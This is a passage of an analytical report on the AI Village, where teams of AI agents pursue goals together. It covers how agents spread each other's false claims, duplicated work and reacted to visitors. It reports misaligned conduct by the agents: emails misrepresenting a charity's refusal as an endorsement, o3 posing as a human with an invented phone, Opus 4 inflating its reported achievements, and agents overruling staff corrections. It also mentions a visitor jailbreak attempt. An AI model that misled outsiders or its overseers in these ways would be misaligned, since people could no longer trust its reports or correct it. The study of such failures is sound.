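In autumn 2025, during a Village goal to reduce global poverty, Claude agents built a tool that checks whether people qualify for benefits and offered it to charities. Only Heifer International answered, and it turned them down. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told its teammates that the refusal was "social proof" that the tool was useful. Tekofsky found that the other Claudes repeated this claim in dozens of emails, embellishing it more each time, and that GPT-5 did much the same in the few it sent. Claude Opus 4.1 had received its own rejection from Heifer and understood it correctly. But its memory contained both that rejection and Sonnet's claim, and it later wrote that Heifer was using the tool around the world. Gemini 2.5 Pro's seven emails were truthful.

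In the other case, from August 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had borrowed play money on the prediction market Manifold, and people were asking it to repay the loan. GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai whose goal was to look after the agents' well-being, told the team that the requests were a "coordinated 3-party pressure campaign". About half an hour later, Opus 4.6 wrote in its memory that it should ignore all such pressure, and it later refused to repay. *When AIs Enable Each Other's Misperceptions*, a reconstruction by the viewer floomf2653 from the Village's recordings, argues that GLM's description was the deciding factor. The description probably contributed, but somebody had just broken into Opus's account, and Opus also said that repaying would contradict its goal.

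| False or doubtful claim | Who made it | Who went along |
|---|---|---|
| A list of 93 contacts | o3 (OpenAI) | Two Claudes and Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Broken interfaces | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | Claude models |
| Heifer's approval | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | Other Claudes, GPT-5 |
| An egg in GPT-5's spacing | DeepSeek-V3.2 (DeepSeek) | Every other agent |
| Sonnet's denial | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | Several agents, including Opus 4.5 |
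| A pressure campaign | GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 |

The agents didn't defer to any one model family. The wrong claims they followed came from models of five developers, and they agreed to nearly every request, whoever made it. Claudes appear most often among the followers, but they were also the largest family in the Village for most of this time, so this may be only weak evidence that they follow more readily.

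Speaking first doesn't explain why teams followed a wrong teammate either. In most of these cases the agent that made the claim was the first to raise the subject, and often the only one to discuss it. But the team accepted Sonnet's denial even though Opus 4.5 had spoken first and the log supported Opus 4.5.

Kozobarich and Horwitz think that compliant models defer to confident ones, and this fits more of the cases. o3, Gemini and DeepSeek all stated guesses as facts. Confidence is a poor guide to who is right, though. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, models' average confidence in their initial answers was 99 per cent when they were right and 97 per cent when they were wrong. Deference to confidence doesn't explain why visitors who flatly denied that the list existed persuaded no one for days, or why agents believed a denial over a timestamped log.

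An agent also seems more likely to follow a wrong teammate when it is unsure of its own answer. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) tested twelve models on nine tasks while a group pressed them towards an answer. Each model tended to conform most on the tasks that were hardest for models generally. The six models that could reliably solve the tasks conformed 10 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for people in Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, where a unanimous group gave wrong answers about the lengths of lines. *CONCAT* (2026) summarises earlier work in which models that began confident were harder to sway. The contact list was a very hard case because no agent could search every place a file might be.

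But several of the other claims were easy to check, and the agents still didn't check them. The log of Sonnet's confession was available, and Opus 4.1 had Heifer's refusal in its own notes. The false claims that teammates quickly rejected were the ones they had a reason to test. In March 2026 they were already running the game that Gemini said was broken, and in June staff had asked them to judge for themselves. Anthropic concludes that all its models understand in the abstract that a consensus isn't necessarily evidence, but aren't disposed to act on this unprompted.

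## Why did agents duplicate work or ignore one another?

Village agents agreed to nearly every request a teammate made, but they regularly missed work a teammate had already done. Sometimes two agents did the same job without knowing it, or one agent made something useful that the rest never used. Agents also kept adding to projects that needed cutting and wrote records that nobody opened.

### Two agents, one helper sheet

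On 13 June 2026, the day of the showcase at The Fold, Larissa Schiavo asked the agents for a one-page guide for two friends coming to help with the demos and games. Claude Opus 4.8 produced one within minutes, and Gemini 3.5 Flash immediately posted its own announcement of the same file. According to AI Digest's machine-written account of the day, both agents had done the job, and this happened several times.

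It is hard to tell how much work the agents wasted. Gemini may have written a second guide from scratch or announced the one Opus had just saved. The screenshots in AI Digest's dataset would probably show which it did.

The same agents divided other jobs that day without trouble by claiming them in advance. But an agent can finish a one-page guide in a few minutes, so it may not post about the guide until it is done. By then, a teammate may have started the same one.

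*Single-Agent Generation Surpasses Multi-Agent Systems in Semantic Diversity* (2026) describes a similar problem under controlled conditions. The study gave a single agent and multi-agent systems the same prompts, on tasks that call for many different ideas. The single agent's ideas were more varied. The paper attributes this to the single agent being able to see its earlier answers and avoid repeating them, whereas agents working in parallel often arrive at overlapping ideas.

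### Gemini's illustrations

Gemini 2.5 Pro spent part of the 2025 event project making art for the team's story. It first tried to post an image in the group chat as base64, which encodes a picture as a long string of characters, but the chat cut the string off. It then emailed one image to all its teammates, who received it but ignored it. Gemini never sent the other images, and AI Digest staff, who called the art amazing, had to retrieve it from Gemini's computer after the event.

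Staff couldn't explain why the other agents didn't use the image or why Gemini gave up. The choice of email may have mattered, because every prompt contains the latest chat messages but an agent sees its inbox only when it opens it. Binksmith wrote a year later that even the newer agents often didn't read or act on incoming email. Also, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was making the slides, and there is no mention of Gemini asking it to add the image. By contrast, o3's invented contact list had come with an instruction.

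Other contributions never reached teammates. Sonnet built an audience poll on the website Mentimeter and never shared it. o3 started an invitation page but couldn't get past the text-message check.

### The Global Data Mosaic

In mid-August 2025, staff gave the agents a few days' holiday and told them about a new tool for asking people to do things in the physical world. The agents brainstormed uses for it. Kozobarich reports that Claude Opus 4 proposed a global artwork visible from a satellite and that Gemini 2.5 Pro scaled this down to a scavenger hunt. Then everyone started adding to it, and within five minutes the plan included time capsules buried around the world, a story passed between continents, environmental sensor readings, surveys of civic infrastructure and a zoomable world map. o3 began a flowchart with an analytics dashboard and three datasets. The agents called each other's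 ideas "brilliant" and "highly creative".

Kozobarich points out that each step made sense given the one before. A scavenger hunt needs locations, locations may need metadata, and metadata seem to need a dashboard, but nobody asked whether four agents could run any of this.

According to the machine-written timeline from AI Digest, the project got stuck on the online form where people were to submit their photos and readings. o3 made the form, but its link worked only for o3. The agents tested four different addresses that day, and the others got error pages from all of them. Meanwhile, the other agents prepared to handle data that nobody could submit. Sonnet wrote documentation, a dashboard design and code to process the answers, Opus built a second dashboard to monitor them, and Gemini attempted some scripts.

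On the third day a human found the right link and pasted it into the chat. The form opened for everyone, but only Sonnet could type in it, apparently because the others had a different version of Firefox. The agents had announced a launch on 20 August, but staff set the next goal on 18 August.

The agents duplicated little or no work here. Each had its own part, and the parts fitted together, but most were useless until the form worked. An agent can add a part on its own, but cutting one means telling a teammate to drop its idea, which is awkward for agents that praise every idea.

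Other agents have shown the same habit. Kozobarich compares it to an experiment by the political scientist Andy Hall, who asked agents to write themselves a constitution for making policy recommendations. The constitution grew from 200 words to nearly 10,000, and the agents spent more time debating procedure than policy. Newer models in the Village still overproduce, judging by AI Digest's machine summary of a contest in the summer of 2026, which mentions "sprawling documentation empires". But agents do cut when someone tells them to. During preparations for the showcase, Schiavo asked the agents to remove the duplication in the shared repository, and they immediately reduced it to one main operating document.

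### Documents nobody opens

Binksmith told The Cognitive Revolution that the early agents kept writing Google Docs and struggling to share them, although they could have typed the same text into the group chat. He suspected that they were imitating human professionals, and that the mention of Google accounts in their prompts encouraged them. When he suggested using the chat, they agreed to ban Google Docs, but then began writing documents in LibreOffice, an office program on their own computers, where no teammate could open them. The separate donation trackers in the first fundraiser seem to come from the same habit.

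The agents could share work more easily once they kept their projects on GitHub and could search the chat history, but they didn't read more of what others had shared. Kozobarich found that they wrote guides for newcomers without pointing newcomers to them, and recorded lessons that they later had to learn again. She cites TerraLingua, a study in which agents in a simulated world could leave written artifacts behind. Information lasted when later agents read, changed and combined these artifacts, while unused ones added little to the group's memory.

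The scaffold gives agents little reason to read shared guides. An agent's own notes appear in every prompt, but a shared guide appears only if the agent remembers it exists and decides to open it. If consolidating the notes removes the reference to a guide, even its author may not know where to find it.

Reading more wouldn't necessarily solve this. Tekofsky classed GPT-5.4's constant history searches during the 2026 fundraiser as a new type of busywork.

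### Blind spots, delays and jobs without an owner

Much of this happened because the agents worked on separate computers and couldn't see each other's screens. o3 reasonably believed that the link to its form was fine, because the form worked when o3 tested it in a private browser window. Its teammates had equally good reason to believe that the link was broken. The machine summary suggests that o3 was copying the address for editing the form instead of the one for filling it in. A colleague who could see o3's screen might have spotted the mistake in seconds.

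Delays in reading the chat, such as the one that made Opus 4.8 answer its cue late at the showcase, matter most for short jobs. Suppose a job takes five minutes and a message takes one minute to reach everybody. If agents announce a job when they start it, a teammate can duplicate it only by starting within the first minute, compared with six minutes if they announce it when they finish. Requiring agents to claim jobs before starting would therefore prevent most collisions, but not when two agents answer the same request at once.

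Consolidation can also make an agent ignore the whole team. *Claude Plays... Whatever it Wants*, Binksmith's staff account of the goal that followed the Mosaic, gives o3 as an example. o3 added the new goal to its memory but left its old to-do items there. It spent almost the entire week looking for a spreadsheet called the "environment matrix", left over from the Mosaic. Staff reminded it of the new goal on the first day, and it complied for one computer session. Binksmith thinks the spreadsheet probably never existed. The machine summary of the holiday credits o3 with creating it, perhaps based only on o3's own claim.

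The helper sheet had no agreed owner, and Schiavo asked the agents as a group, so each had equal reason to respond. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's multi-agent system overview a must read for CIOs* quotes a warning from Anthropic that agents without detailed task descriptions can "duplicate work, leave gaps, or fail to find necessary information". Anthropic was describing systems in which a lead agent assigns tasks to others, so appointing a leader doesn't remove the problem if the leader's instructions are vague. Work can also go undone when it has a named owner, as o3's venue search showed.

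### When copying a teammate paid off

The new goal that o3 ignored was a five-day contest in August 2025, in which seven agents spent three hours a day trying to complete as many computer games as possible. By Binksmith's count, they won none. The machine-written part of AI Digest's *Complete as many games as you can in a week!* (2025) credits Claude Opus 4.1 with finishing a game of Mahjongg Solitaire and calls it the likely winner, but staff found that Opus 4.1 had never matched a pair of tiles.

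Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried chess, solitaire, Sudoku and Minesweeper without success, then followed Claude Opus 4 to *2048*, a puzzle about merging numbered tiles. The game suits an agent that often misreads the screen, because even random moves get quite far. Sonnet's best score was 3,076 and Opus 4's was 3,036. Grok 4 copied a worse choice when it took up Minesweeper after GPT-5, whose moves Binksmith judged about as good as random.

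Staff later repeated the goal without letting the agents share information in the group chat. According to Tekofsky, those agents stuck with whatever game they started with. In the Village, agents announced which games were going well, others copied them, and the copiers scored higher in total than they would have playing alone. She doesn't give the scores or the number of repeats, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

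Copying helped because each agent had its own score, so two agents could play *2048* without getting in each other's way. If two agents write the same guide, the team still gets only one guide. Tekofsky still says the sharing backfired on the contest, presumably because a copier's score is weaker evidence of its own judgement. The chat made copying possible, but agents didn't always copy. GPT-5 settled on Minesweeper within a minute and stayed with it all week while its teammates reported progress elsewhere.

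### One agent against the whole Village

In a few experiments, AI Digest staff gave a Village goal to one agent working alone, and it was typically about as effective as the whole Village. Tekofsky reports this in a single sentence of her review of 2025, without saying which models or goals they tried or how they measured effectiveness. Equal effectiveness is a poor result for the team, because ten agents cost roughly ten times as much to run as one for the same hours.

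Duplicated and unused work would produce this result, as would teammates such as o3 leading good agents astray. But the goals may also have been ones where extra agents couldn't help much. Four agents announcing one fundraiser, for example, don't reach four times as many people. A single agent also keeps the plan, the passwords and the unfinished files in one place.

Developers report similar disappointments with systems they designed more carefully. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* describes teams that spent months on elaborate designs with several agents, then got equivalent results by improving a single agent's prompt. It also identifies three situations in which several agents consistently do better than one, so the choice depends on the task, and it may depend on the model too. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026)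 reached the conclusion in its title by varying only the models' capability and how the agents coordinated, while keeping the prompts, tools and computing budget constant. The Village experiments had no such controls, so they can't show whether the team was wasteful or merely unnecessary.

### Eighteen copies of one branch name

Anthropic's August 2026 study of Claude agents offers a comparison with single-model teams. The researchers asked swarms of identical agents to build a fantasy browser game. Each agent had its own virtual machine and shared a forum and a code repository with the rest of its swarm, much like the setup in the Village.

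In an early version, 30 agents started at the same moment. Each could create a branch, a separate line of work on the code, and give it any name. Eighteen chose "mvp-game-loop". If every copy has a 60 per cent chance of picking that name, at least two in a team of four will pick it 82 per cent of the time.

The agents duplicated projects as well as names. When the researchers asked each agent in a swarm to create something impressive, over half built either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that could compile itself. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could talk to each other throughout. In another experiment, agents competing for a limited job queue checked it so often that one run had 2.4 million requests and 117 accepted jobs.

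The full game experiment ran for 12 hours with swarms of 10 to 80 agents. The researchers counted how many pull requests, or proposed sets of changes, were merged into the main copy of the code. To measure code sharing, they took the proportion of each file an agent worked on that other agents had written, then averaged these proportions, with more weight on files where the agent had written a larger share. An agent that wrote all of one file and a tenth of another would score about 0.08, while one that wrote half of each would score 0.5.

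| Models | Pull requests merged | Code sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Few | Worked on the same files, but their changes often conflicted |
| Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview | Most | Very little |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Most | Relatively high, though low in absolute terms |

With 80 agents each, the Sonnet 4.6 swarm opened 876 pull requests and the Opus 4.6 swarm opened 980, but they abandoned many after conflicts. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided such conflicts mainly by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with real work on shared files. Telling the agents which teams to form, or appointing a chief executive, made little difference.

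A high merge rate doesn't rule out duplication, because two agents can write the same feature in separate files and merge both without a conflict. The agents that kept to themselves may have duplicated quite a lot of work, and neither measure would show it. The games were bad regardless of which model built them.

### Would a mixed team duplicate less?

Mixing model families would probably reduce duplicated work when agents have many options and choose at the same time. Copies of one model with the same prompt tend to make the same first choice, and Anthropic expects more variety outside the laboratory, where agents will have different histories and won't all be Claudes. Two examples from the Village give some support for this. On the first morning of the 2026 event goal, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 proposed different events. In the gaming week, GPT-5 stuck with one game while Gemini 2.5 Pro tried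 more than 19.

Mixing model families does much less to prevent duplicate work when the job determines what to do. Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash come from different developers, but both responded to Schiavo's request because any competent agent would have. In the first fundraiser, an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model both began by looking up GiveWell's recommended charities. Different training also wouldn't have helped Gemini's teammates notice an email.

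The two sets of evidence can't show how large the benefit of mixing families is. Village agents differ in their memories as well as their models, so either could account for their different choices. Anthropic reports no swarm that mixed families, and its results changed drastically from one generation of Claude to the next. A comparison between the Village's mixed team of 2025 and a Claude swarm of 2026 would therefore reflect the age of the models more than the mixture.

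## How did human visitors change what the team did?

Until the summer of 2025, anyone who opened the Village website could post in the agents' group chat. Visitors' messages appeared in the agents' prompts next to those from teammates, so a stranger could change the day's work with one message. Binksmith told The Cognitive Revolution that the visitors who stayed, and who wrote most of the messages, were usually helpful. Others wanted to see what they could make the agents do.

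### A phone call and a shop name that was too long

The visitor who offered to phone a venue in June 2025 pointed out that the agents could book online instead, while they were still working out what the caller should say. According to AI Digest, the agents began trying to book online, but they still wanted to call other venues and weren't sure anyone would offer again. So they tried to open accounts with Zoom, TextNow, Google Voice and Twilio, which can all carry calls or text messages. The team still had no venue when staff ended the search, and Gemini 2.5 Pro kept trying to get into TextNow afterwards.

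Most of the help visitors gave was simpler. During the first fundraiser, Claude 3.7 Sonnet decided to thank the donors because thanks tend to bring in further gifts. It wrote the email and then made up an email address. Tekofsky recalls that a human had to explain that the address wasn't real and that debugging wouldn't fix it. Visitors also reminded the event team that it had no budget and coached agents through CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. According to the machine-written timeline on AI Digest, visitors taught the agents to paste links instead of typing them from memory, after o3 repeatedly shared incomplete links to the sign-up form.

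The most valuable tip may have come on 30 June 2025, early in the contest to run the most profitable merchandise shop. Claude Opus 4 had spent more than 75 minutes on a "Create store" button that seemed broken when a visitor called paleink told it that its shop name was too long. If the machine-generated summary in AI Digest's *Create your own merch store* is right, Opus opened the shop and reported its first sale that day. It later won the contest.

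Visitors could solve such problems with one sentence, even if they were no better than Opus at running a shop, because they could see every agent's screen and teammates couldn't.

### A mascot, a pizza and Olivia Zhao

The agents readily took up visitors' ideas. When someone suggested a mascot for the event, Opus responded enthusiastically and started designing one called Kibo-chan, and Gemini made its own version with an image generator. Neither appeared in the finished story. Someone else suggested that the agents keep diaries, but staff couldn't tell whether diaries would support the agents' long-term memory or merely distract them.

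After Larissa Schiavo read the story aloud in Dolores Park, a visitor proposed that the agents order food for the guests. Schiavo asked for cheese pizza, and the agents tried one delivery site after another, but they had no credit card. A few minutes later, a running group picnicking nearby offered its leftover cheese pizzas, which the agents had not arranged. Schiavo counted three boxes, but another guest told the agents in the chat that there had been two.

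One visitor's suggestion affected the team for longer. Venues weren't answering the agents' emails, and the visitor thought the signature "Claude 3.7 Sonnet" might make them look like spam. Sonnet renamed itself Claude Sinclair, o3 renamed itself Olivia Zhao, and teammates started calling o3 Olivia in the chat. The visitor may have been right about the spam, but the names hid from venues that they were dealing with AI, and there is no sign that the names brought any replies. The change also gave a human identity to o3, which already claimed it could make phone calls. o3 later told Schiavo that it was Olivia Zhao and had a mobile phone. It had invented the phone, but it was using the name because of the visitor's suggestion.

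The vote on o3's leadership seems to have been the visitors' idea, so they also influenced how the team was organised. This makes it hard to call the team self-organising, at least in those months.

### Who took the bait?

Staff recorded how visitors distracted individual agents during the first fundraiser. Sonnet made a version of the brick-breaking arcade game Arkanoid. Gemini gave maths lessons in Spanish. Claude 3.5 Sonnet watched cat videos and briefly explored the connection between effective altruism (EA) and the video game brand EA Sports. Visitors also invited the agents to take a break with the word puzzle Wordle, asked for a four-day itinerary for Warsaw, and prompted them to try to create a page on OnlyFans, a subscription site known for adult content. Staff introduced chat moderation earlier than they had planned.

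Tekofsky says all the agents could be distracted like this but mostly stayed on task. How readily an agent gave in to visitors doesn't seem to have predicted how good a fundraiser it was, since Sonnet built the arcade game and still did most of the work. In the accounts of these episodes, no agent tells a teammate to ignore a visitor and get back to the task.

Opus developed its own defence. Binksmith found that at one point Opus's memory held a running list of which visitors were helpful and which it shouldn't trust, though it stayed polite to nearly everyone in the chat. The list could protect the other agents only if Opus warned them.

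The evidence on deliberate manipulation is patchier. During the event project, some visitors promoted a "Liberation protocol". According to the machine-written timeline, the agents lost hours to code repositories about "AI consciousness liberation", but the timeline doesn't include their names or what they did with the material. On the holiday that followed, the team "narrowly avoided" a jailbreak (an attempt to talk a model out of its rules) by a visitor with an esoteric productivity framework, according to a machine summary on AI Digest. The summary leaves out whether one agent warned the others.

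The squirrel hoax is much better documented. On 27 June 2025, the second day of the shop contest, a visitor called BearSquirrel announced that squirrel stocks had fallen and Japanese bears were up. Others joined in under names such as POTUS_live and SEC Squirrel. According to the machine summary, they reported a 35 per cent presidential subsidy for Japanese bears, a 9,872 per cent rise in goldfish, and a European ban on squirrel merchandise.

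Gemini 2.5 Pro's own post about the contest, *I'm Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected*, describes how it dropped its design of a neural network blooming like a flower. Within half an hour of proposing it, Gemini was working on a bear in the style of a Japanese woodblock print. Two minutes later the visitors moved on to goldfish, but Gemini decided to stay with the subsidised bears.

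Staff wrote in a caption on Gemini's post that Gemini was the only agent to follow through on selling such merchandise. According to the machine summary, Sonnet also created an "AI VILLAGE SQUIRREL SQUAD" shirt. Both accounts could be true if Sonnet never put the shirt on sale, but staff are the better source. According to the same summary, Gemini never listed a product, whereas staff credit its shop with four orders and $22 in profit.

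Nobody seems to have told Gemini that the market news was a joke. The agents were now rivals, so they had less reason to tell it, though they still shared technical fixes. The hoax probably did little damage. Gemini lost far more time to its own misclicks, and the customers were often Village viewers, so a bear that some of them had helped to invent might have sold better than a neural flower.

### The chat closes

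Staff made the chat agent-only during the shop contest, which ran from 26 June to 15 July 2025. Tekofsky puts the change midway through the contest. According to an editor's note in Gemini's post, it came soon after the hoax, but paleink was still helping on 30 June, so early July seems most likely. Binksmith later said the chat was open from April to August, though his August date may be approximate.

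According to the note, staff closed the chat to see what strategies the agents would adopt, and how well they would carry them out, without human advice. With the chat closed, staff could be more confident that the agents had come up with a strategy themselves. Binksmith adds that the first agents were so bad at using computers and deciding what to do that they needed close human guidance, while newer ones could soon act independently.

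Outside influence couldn't be ruled out, because the agents still read the web and received email, but in practice email was a poor substitute for the chat. AI Digest quotes a December 2025 message in which an admin mentioned that some agents had emails from people who wanted to get in touch, and suggested clearing their inboxes as a side-quest. Gemini 3 Pro did this by archiving every email at once.

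The agents kept achieving things after the visitors left. They recruited 39 people for an experiment they designed, and Claude Opus 4.5 gained 98 subscribers to its Substack newsletter in a week. Tekofsky calls these later achievements almost fully autonomous, though viewers often served as the audience. She includes about $200 in merchandise sales, but Opus made its first sale while visitors were still in the chat. The team was also growing and gaining newer models, so we can't tell from its later record how much the visitors had helped.

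Gemini's trouble with its shop suggests what the agents may have lost without visitors to help them. Gemini misclicked for most of two weeks and, on 9 July, published an article titled "A Desperate Message from a Trapped AI". The next day, a member of staff explained that it was clicking on the wrong things. Opus, by contrast, had been stuck for a little over an hour when a visitor stepped in. But Gemini was much worse at clicking than Opus, and it might not have listened to a visitor, since it had ignored a reply from the Village's help desk.

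Bad behaviour continued after the chat closed. The Claudes sent their emails about invented charity partnerships that autumn, without any visitor prompting them. Staff also had to intervene in the experiment to keep the agents from unintentionally misleading participants about payment or ethics board approval.

### Why did donations fall?

The two fundraisers give some evidence of what visitors contributed, although the chat was not the only thing that changed between them. The first team raised $1,984 with an open chat, and a more capable team raised $510 a year later with a closed one. Tekofsky attributes the drop mainly to a smaller and less excited human audience, since most of the 2025 donations had come from people watching. She thinks interest fell partly because viewers could no longer chime in, prod the agents or help them, and partly because an AI fundraiser was less of a novelty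 by 2026, when people were using agents at work.

Those two causes would both show up as fewer viewers, so the totals can't separate them. Several other things changed too:

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | Open to visitors | Agents only |
| Main promotion | Twitter, with hundreds of followers | Mostly sites for AI agents |
| Contacting strangers | No approval needed | Only with staff approval |
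| Charities | Helen Keller International, Malaria Consortium | Doctors Without Borders |
| Supporters | 26 | 17 |
| Average gift | $76 | $30 |

The last two rows complicate the explanation. The total fell by a factor of 3.9 because the number of supporters fell by a factor of 1.5 and the average gift fell by a factor of 2.5. The second team would have raised about $780 if 26 people had given the 2026 average, and about $1,300 if its 17 supporters had given the 2025 average. Smaller gifts therefore account for more of the fall than fewer givers do, but a smaller audience would most directly reduce the number of givers.

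The closed chat may also have affected the size of gifts. Binksmith said in the 2025 interview that people were happy to do things for the agents because they liked them and found their struggles endearing. Someone who has spent an evening coaching Sonnet through a website might well give more than someone who comes across an appeal. But with so few supporters, two or three large gifts in 2025 could also explain the difference in averages.

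The 2026 team had some human contact, including the supporter who told GPT-5.4 that it could open a YouTube channel. It also made choices that would have hurt it with any audience. Kozobarich thinks that, even allowing for the rules on outreach, the agents treated proving that the campaign was genuine as the main obstacle. Losing the visitors probably reduced donations to the second campaign, but a campaign aimed mostly at other AIs would probably have raised less than the first one even if the chat had been open.

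### One helper instead of a crowd

For the showcase at The Fold in June 2026, staff brought in Schiavo, who had hosted the reading in Dolores Park a year earlier, as the team's human helper. She had answered Sonnet's tweet in 2025 partly out of curiosity and partly because she thought it would be good to have a precedent of a person earnestly helping AI agents when little was at stake. When she hadn't answered Sonnet's first email after 17 minutes, the agents noted the wait, listed her as their "PRIMARY HOPE" and considered an urgent follow-up.

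She mostly let the agents decide. On the evening of the gathering, she asked them whether to start at 7:05 instead of 7:00, and she counted the audience's votes aloud so that the video stream would capture them. Afterwards she offered to buy a cake and up to $100 of other supplies for a second gathering if the agents sent her a list.

She played a larger part in 2026, judging by the machine-written account on AI Digest. She found the venue and signed for it, suggested the wall where guests' contributions appeared, ran the errands and tested the equipment. She also objected to the agents' rule against printing QR codes, and they dropped it within the hour. Most agents had less influence over their teammates' standing decisions in 2025.

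During the event, Schiavo and the agents gave each other instructions. Schiavo asked the agents to put directions for running the show at the top of her to-do list, and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote them, including two cues for her to post. She then decided when each part began and when to stop waiting for Kimi K2.6. The agents couldn't have done this themselves, because they could barely perceive the room. When a guest called Toshi held a coat hanger up to the camera, Gemini 3.5 Flash identified it as a utility knife, GPT-5.5 as cloth or a strap, and Opus as a blank white rectangle.

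Toshi also told the agents that the evening felt like a "generic AI creativity lab". Opus replied that the agents had played it safe because they couldn't see the room and were afraid of failing in front of people. It then asked the guests for a sharper constraint. No agent is reported to have raised this problem during the week of preparation, when the team could still have changed the programme.

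### Staff as the missing leader

Staff seldom send messages to steer the team, but they have used some to make decisions that a leader inside the team might have made, such as when to give up the 2025 venue search. They also urged the first fundraising team to stop writing documents and progress trackers and do something else.

In October 2025, when the agents were about to choose their own goals, an admin ruled out documents, spreadsheets and tracking supposed bugs, and asked every agent to start each day by stating its current goal, according to a message quoted on AI Digest. In March 2026, staff split the agents into two rooms to improve the game they had built and announced, in another message quoted there, that one agent in each room would be Lead Designer for the first three days. The 2025 teams had to work out such roles themselves.

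Staff left the venue search alone for nearly four weeks, and no teammate took over the lead from o3. This is evidence against the explanation that no leader emerged because staff were always ready to step in.

The scaffold also took over another part of a leader's job by keeping everyone at work. Kozobarich describes Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly promising to make progress after a run of short, broken sessions, then stopping 80 minutes early. It resumed only after repeated automatic reminders. But a reminder can't distinguish useful work from useless work. On the night of the 2026 event, DeepSeek-V3.2 was posting monitoring updates about every two minutes in the other room. When the system told it to do something productive, it paused for eight minutes, then resumed the updates, according to the machine summary.

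### Corrections that the agents overruled

Kozobarich finds that the agents usually accept correction from humans, but sometimes reject it when it contradicts their shared record of events. In one case, they imagined a document and spent a day looking for it. When humans told them it had never existed, they took this as gaslighting. Their logs showed a long search and a serious discussion, but neither was evidence that the document existed.

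The story then became part of the Village's history. In one document, the copy of Claude Opus 4.5 that ran on Claude Code wrote that the agents "chose to trust their collective experience over official pronouncements". An agent that read this later would learn that the group had stood firm, possibly without learning that it had been wrong.

The early agents had little way of telling official messages from any others. Binksmith explained in the interview that nothing in the chat identified the people who ran the Village. The agents had just remembered that he and a colleague could fix things for them. An admin's denial that a file existed therefore arrived in the same form as POTUS_live's message about bears. This may help explain why the team believed the hoax but didn't believe the people who correctly said that the 93-person contact list was imaginary.

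Staff authority wasn't enough to redirect the agents either, even when they knew who was speaking. According to a machine summary, Binksmith repeatedly told them in September 2025 to get on with a debating tournament, but they kept cataloguing bugs. When the agents checked those bugs, they could not reproduce 48 per cent of them. In October, the admin had to tell them again that the bugs were not real and came from their own mistakes.

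Staff had more success when they asked for a single action. The agents picked a park as soon as an admin told them to, and no further action was needed. A false belief is harder to remove because each agent's notes reintroduce it at every new session.

During the sabotage game of March 2026, the Claude Code copy of Opus 4.5 had a technical failure, and its teammates voted it out. An admin explained the next day that the failure had been real. The agents acknowledged this but let their vote stand. Kozobarich doesn't report that the admin asked them to reverse it, so this wasn't quite disobedience, and the rules kept a player out only until the following day. But one agent then wrote in its memory that Claude Code had been "falsely claiming platform issues", and that note could outlast both the game and the admin's explanation.

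## Which roles did each developer's models tend to take?

By September 2025, five months into the project, staff were describing the agents by family. In *The Persona-lities of the AI Village*, Tekofsky called Anthropic's models earnest and agreeable "work horses" and OpenAI's "mildly confused spreadsheet enthusiasts". She called Google's only model at the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro, an "ambitious tortured soul". Her description of Anthropic's models has held up best. Newer OpenAI and Google models behave so differently from the ones she watched that the old labels are a poor guide to what they do in a team now.

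### Claude: from doing the work to running it

Claude agents achieved the most on nearly every goal in 2025, according to Tekofsky's review of that year, though the early Claudes rarely told anyone what to do. Claude Opus 4 made a $126 profit in the shop contest, against about $40 for its competitors. Tekofsky also credits it with the only "skillful" win of the gaming week, although Binksmith had counted no wins. Other families clearly won only two goals. o3 won the debates, and DeepSeek-V3.2 won the chess tournament by letting the chess program Stockfish choose its moves.

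AI Village's *The AI Village in Numbers*, which covers the first 24 weeks, credits a Claude with much of the work or the win on four goals, namely the fundraiser, the park event, the shop contest and the gaming week. Claudes made up about half the team for the first three goals and three of the seven agents for the fourth. If the top agent had been drawn at random each time, a Claude would have come first on all four about 5 per cent of the time, so luck probably doesn't explain this record. But the four results aren't independent, because only two agents, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4, produced them, and they kept their memories and accounts from one goal to the next.

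The early Claudes' main advantage was that they kept working on the assigned task. Sonnet was the slowest agent in the Village, yet staff judged other agents against it and questioned why any that did worse were there. By the end of 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 worked at nearly double Sonnet's pace. It played 15 chess matches to Sonnet's eight, and made 18 exhibits to Sonnet's eight for the agents' digital museum of their year.

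Their main weakness was exaggeration. Opus 4 often reported at least twice what it had achieved, and once claimed to have completed more than 50 benchmark tests when it had done only a fraction of them. This is a serious problem in a team whose members can't see each other's screens, because they have good reason to believe what their most productive agent reports.

Later Claude models did more checking, especially Opus 4.5 on the January 2026 game and Fable 5 before the showcase. They also began to direct their teammates. Sonnet had rarely asked other agents for anything. Opus 4.8 made hundreds of requests, though for much of that time its assigned goal was to help the others. By November 2026, Fable 5.2 was leading the agent census.

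In an early 2026 interview with Thing of Things, *Shoshannah Tekofsky on how AI agents suck at personality tests*, Tekofsky described the Claudes as very similar from one version to the next, except for Haiku 4.5, the small, fast model, which kept urging itself to hurry. A model's job in the team can still change from carrying out requests to making them while its earnest manner stays the same.

### OpenAI: no common role

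OpenAI's models differed from each other much more. GPT-4o paused itself, GPT-4.1 filled the chat with messages and o3 gave orders. Tekofsky calls o3 and GPT-5 notorious for working on spreadsheets for weeks instead of pursuing the assigned goal. One of o3's spreadsheets, called a "master spreadsheet", reached 856 rows.

One of o3's detours was less foolish than it first seemed. Binksmith wrote that the "environment matrix" o3 had hunted for had probably never existed, but about a week later Tekofsky reported that the file was real and that o3 had forgotten to name it. The teammates who had believed in the file were right, although o3 was still working on the wrong goal. Staff had assumed that the agents were hallucinating, the agents had thought staff were gaslighting them, and Tekofsky apologised to Opus. Kozobarich writes about agents who rejected a human correction over an imaginary document,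 but if she means this dispute, as she seems to, the document was real.

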